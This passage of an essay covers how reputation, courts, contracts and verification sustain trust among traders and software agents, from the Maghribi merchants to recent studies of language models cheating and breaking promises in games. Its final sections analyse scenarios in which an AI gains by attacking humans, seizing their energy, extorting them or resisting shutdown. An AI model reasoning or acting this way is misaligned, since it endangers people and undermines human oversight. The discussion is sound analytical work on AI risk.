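Agents also gain more from cheating when partners are easy to replace. An agent that cheats and finds a new partner after one bad week gets 5 and then 1, while an honest agent gets 3 and 3, so cheating is the better choice unless the agent is perfectly patient. If finding a new partner takes two bad weeks, honesty is the better choice when *d* is at least about 0.62. Software agents that can open a new account in seconds and choose among thousands of partners have little reason to trust each other unless somebody keeps track of who has cheated.

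### Merchants without a strong state

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders shipped goods across the Mediterranean for agents to sell. An agent in Sicily could easily report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The economist Avner Greif studied letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue and argued in a 1993 article that the merchants solved this problem by writing to each other about how agents behaved and refusing to hire any agent who had cheated a member of the group. In one of his examples, from around 1055, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with an agent in Jerusalem because they believed he was an embezzler.

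A boycott like this makes it much harder for a cheat to replace the partners he loses. A merchant might be tempted to break it if the cheat was the best salesman in town, but Greif argued that each merchant had a selfish reason to join. An agent whom everyone else refuses to hire has little future business to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more than other agents to keep him honest.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They argued that the letters show Maghribi merchants using courts and doing business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows a closed coalition punishing anyone collectively. Greif replied the same year that courts had only a marginal role in disputes with overseas agents. Both sides accept that reputation mattered to these merchants but disagree about whether it worked without legal enforcement, and a few hundred letters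 that survived by chance may not be enough to settle that. The Maghribi case is therefore decent evidence that gossip helps traders trust each other, but weak evidence that it can replace courts.

Gossip also becomes less reliable as a market grows, because nobody can write to everyone. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) proposed an arrangement that requires less communication. In their model, traders at medieval fairs rarely meet the same partner twice, but a private judge keeps a list of people who owe unpaid damages. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge a small fee to check the partner's record. Only traders who have checked can later complain to the judge, which gives them a reason to pay the fee. The judge cannot seize anything, but nobody will deal honestly with a trader who is on the list.

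This can work with the payoffs in the weekly game. Suppose checking costs 0.25 and the judge orders a cheat to pay the victim 3. A trader who cheats and then pays ends up with 2 before the checking fee, less than the 3 from honest trade. Refusing to pay saves 3 now but reduces every later week's gain from 2.75 to 1. Paying is therefore better if *d* is at least about 0.63, even though the trader may never meet the victim again.

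The judge could also be dishonest, for example by threatening to put honest traders on the list unless they paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues showed that a judge who earns enough from fees has a reason not to risk that business, so the judge's honesty also depends on future income.

The model by Milgrom, North and Weingast takes the Champagne fairs in France as its example, and the fairs turned out to be an awkward choice. Edwards and Ogilvie pointed out that public officials ran courts there and could enforce judgments. The model still shows that a market of strangers needs at least lasting identities, a shared record and someone to decide disputes. In Vending-Bench Arena, management did not decide disputes and answered every complaint with the same automatic message.

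### Language models and their promises

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these arrangements directly, using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points, which is close to a commercial motive, and had the models play in every possible combination.

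The models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and whoever names the lower price earns more. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. The fourth was a three-player public goods game.

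In the repeated version, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round. Honesty in the prisoner's dilemma again requires a *d* of at least 0.5, so this chance was more than high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In the reputation versions, players changed partners every round but could see how their new partner had recently behaved. A mediator was a program that played for anyone who let it decide, following a plan that everyone could read in advance. A contract made players pay each other depending on what they did. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

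A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma by making anyone who cheats a cooperating partner pay that partner 2. The cheater then gets 1 instead of 3, and the victim gets 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which better-performing models gradually replaced worse ones:

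| Arrangement | Share of possible gain, all six models | After weaker performers lost ground |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing the partner's record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement, all the models except the older GPT-4o cheated almost every time. The same models with the same goal cooperated most of the time once they could sign contracts. This is very clear evidence for the circumstances version of the claim, although the models could only withhold cooperation, not attack.

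Contracts and mediators worked best for the stronger models. With a mediator, Claude, GPT-5.2 and the two versions of Gemini each earned between 76 and 87 percent of what full cooperation would have paid them, while GPT-4o earned only 24 percent. The stronger models' results varied more with contracts. Gemini without reasoning earned 114 percent, which is possible because contracts can transfer money between players. Claude earned only 56 percent, and Tewolde and colleagues thought it was sometimes too nice.

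Surprisingly, the models did worst with reputation, the arrangement that Greif thought had sustained the Maghribi traders. In theory, traders need to know about a partner's past partners, because someone who refused to deal with a cheat deserves no punishment. But giving the models this information made them less cooperative. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with those who had no record. The models may have had trouble with long histories, or a few persistent cheats may have made them suspicious of everyone.

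An agent may also judge its partners correctly but fail to act on that judgment. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) separates the two problems, judging partners and acting on those judgments, by letting agents carry trust scores from one negotiation to the next. It calls the unused value of this information the "trust–agreement gap".

Agents that make promises don't always keep them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six somewhat older models on a board game. Each player had to cross red and blue squares to reach a goal, using up a chip of the matching color for each square, but started with chips of only one color. Players could promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves. Each unused chip was worth 5 points at the end, so a player that no longer needed its partner could gain by breaking its promise.

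On average, the models failed to honor 32 percent of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B, although both had instructions to maximize their own score. As in the vending contest, an agent's stated goal was a poor predictor of how it treated its partners.

Wyse and colleagues had pairs of language models play a board game in which they traded chips to reach a goal. Contracts that a program carried out automatically raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time with these contracts, 61 percent without any, and 46 percent with contracts in ordinary English that another language model interpreted. The English contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but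 players often treated them as a reason to refuse trades they still needed. The results for individual models are rough because most played each board only once, and each was paired with a copy of itself.

In both studies, the experimenters' software enforced the contracts. In the board game, a player scored zero if it could not supply a chip it owed under an automatic contract. Real contracts need someone to decide what happened and make the losing party pay.

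Everything that helps agents keep promises to customers can also help them keep promises to a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between their agents could come at other people's expense. One advantage of contracts over reputation and repeated dealing is that a court can refuse to enforce an agreement to fix prices. But two sellers can keep their prices high without an enforceable agreement if each fears a price war.

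### Proving what an agent was told to do

A trader might want to inspect an unfamiliar software agent's instructions, which is impossible with a human merchant. *RAILS* (2026) describes systems from Google, Visa and Mastercard that already offer part of this by confirming who an agent works for and what its user has authorized. An agent with valid permission can still buy the wrong thing.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a stricter check, which so far exists only in a simulation. Before an agent runs, a monitor compares the agent's model, its tools and a fingerprint of its system prompt with approved versions, and blocks the agent if anything differs. Changing even one character of the prompt changes the fingerprint.

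Checking an agent's model and prompt could partly solve the problem that agents can easily change identities. An agent that cheated and came back under a new name would still have the same model and prompt, so other traders could judge it by how that combination had behaved before. An owner could change a word of the prompt to get a new fingerprint, but careful traders might then treat the agent as a stranger. The check is much weaker evidence of motive, since different models can behave very differently under the same instruction.

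*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes proof of what an owner authorized from proof that the agent followed its rule, and shows that agents may fail to reach a deal even with both. Suppose a seller's agent must leave the buyer 20 percent of an item's value, and the buyer's agent must insist on that share. If the seller's agent thinks the item is worth $100, it asks for $80. If the buyer's agent thinks it is worth $90, it will pay at most $72. Both follow the same rule honestly but don't trade, and proof that the seller followed its rule doesn't help because they disagree about what the item is worth.

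Xie expects verification to give agents more freedom. Owners who can't check the other side give their own agents rigid instructions, such as to demand a large gain from every deal, and so lose some good trades.

Another approach removes the need to trust the agent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent has to attach a mathematical proof to every action, showing that the action stays within the contract. In one example, a travel agent may spend no more than 2,000 and may share personal data only with the consulate. A separate program checks each proof and blocks any action that fails. The contract holds the payment in escrow, and the program releases it once the agent proves it has finished the job. The agent's motive therefore hardly matters. But the method covers only what the parties can define precisely, such as a three-night booking within the budget, and an agent would struggle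 to prove that the hotel is pleasant.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

When a commercial agent makes a deal today, the company behind it usually has assets that a court can seize. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with a future AI that has its own goals. Under current law, its owner could delete it, retrain it or take whatever it earned, and the state would support the owner. They argue that threatening to punish such an AI would achieve little, because it would already expect to be shut down. Both sides would then be playing the one-time game, in which a lone attacker gets 5,000 and attacking is always the better choice.

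A right not to be deleted would be an unreliable solution. To keep the peace, the right would have to give the AI more than the 1,000 it could expect from mutual conflict, and leave humans with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Together, that requires more than 4,000. Humans would have enough to share if attacking while the AI did not were worth 5,000 to them, but not if it were worth 3,999. They would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything it gave the AI would be taken from them.

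Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer contract and property rights, which make both sides richer. Their example of a single trade has the same payoffs as the weekly game above, 3 for honest trade and 5 for cheating. A court that makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs reduces the 5 to 2, so honest trade is the better choice even if the two never trade again. Salib and Goldstein think peace between humans and AIs has to come from the value of many small deals. A contract not to attack each other would not be enough, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

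Salib and Goldstein calculate that trade beats attack after 1,667 rounds, but this depends on a questionable assumption. In their model, an AI that attacks after years of trade ends up with a total of 5,000, as if the attack had erased everything it had gained. If it could keep those gains, it would continue trading only while it expected at least 1,667 more rounds. An AI that could foresee the end of useful trade with humans would therefore attack before that end came. Salib and Goldstein avoid this by assuming that the game has no fixed end.

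Even with contracts, their game has two stable outcomes. If each side expects the other to trade, both trade, but if either expects an attack, it does better by attacking too. They suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and humans could exploit them, because giving up that opportunity would be a believable sign of peaceful intent.

### When the AI no longer needs the trade

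The proposal works only as long as humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this could last a long time, even if AIs become better at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost billing. An AI might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason.

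But an AI can copy itself, so its time is not scarce in the way the lawyer's is. It will probably be short of chips or energy instead. If it needs chips, it can offer people things it can easily provide in return, such as designs for new medicines. Salib and Goldstein concede that if it needs energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes the objection more precise. Suppose an AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only 20 percent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would be 70 percent as productive without people, it gains from any deal that gives them less than 30 percent, so both sides benefit when people get between 20 and 30 percent. If it would be 90 percent as productive without them,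 it will give up at most 10 percent, and even peaceful trade leaves people worse off than if the AI had never existed.

People could demand more if they could hurt the AI. In the second case, if they could destroy 15 percent of its potential output, the most it would give up would rise from 10 to 25 percent, which is enough. But a more capable AI produces more, so the same damage would destroy a smaller share of its output. The AI can also threaten people into accepting less than they had before, which is extortion even if both sides sign the deal.

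Mohseni concludes that once people lose both kinds of leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them, and that an AI with insatiable goals would have to care almost perfectly. A purely commercial AI is one of the worst cases because its goal is insatiable and it does not care about people. Mohseni cites Barnett's 2024 counterargument that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. This seems right for an AI that has enough, but one that always wants more could still benefit from taking the land and energy people use.

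Courts have a similar weakness, because a judgment against an AI means little if nobody can make it pay. The private judge's list works only on traders who need other people's business. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that negotiation relies on a balance of power, and that large imbalances between human groups have usually ended badly for the weaker side. It compares advanced AI to an invasive species because developers design AI to do the things people do.

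Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI strong enough to win at almost no cost. They focus on AIs that would still risk something by fighting, and they want the law to keep those AIs from becoming much stronger. An AI would lose its property and contracts if it bought weapons or improved itself without human oversight. They also suggest a system that could cripple advanced chip production after an AI attack, which might hurt the AI much more than it hurt people.

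These duties would still need enforcement, which rights could hinder if they prevented people from shutting down a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights conflict all the time, and that legal systems already have ways to balance them. An AI could have rights and still face shutdown after due process. It might also cooperate more readily if people could not delete it whenever they liked. But it would have to believe that people would honor the process even when a quick deletion was easier, so people would also have to show that they keep their bargains.
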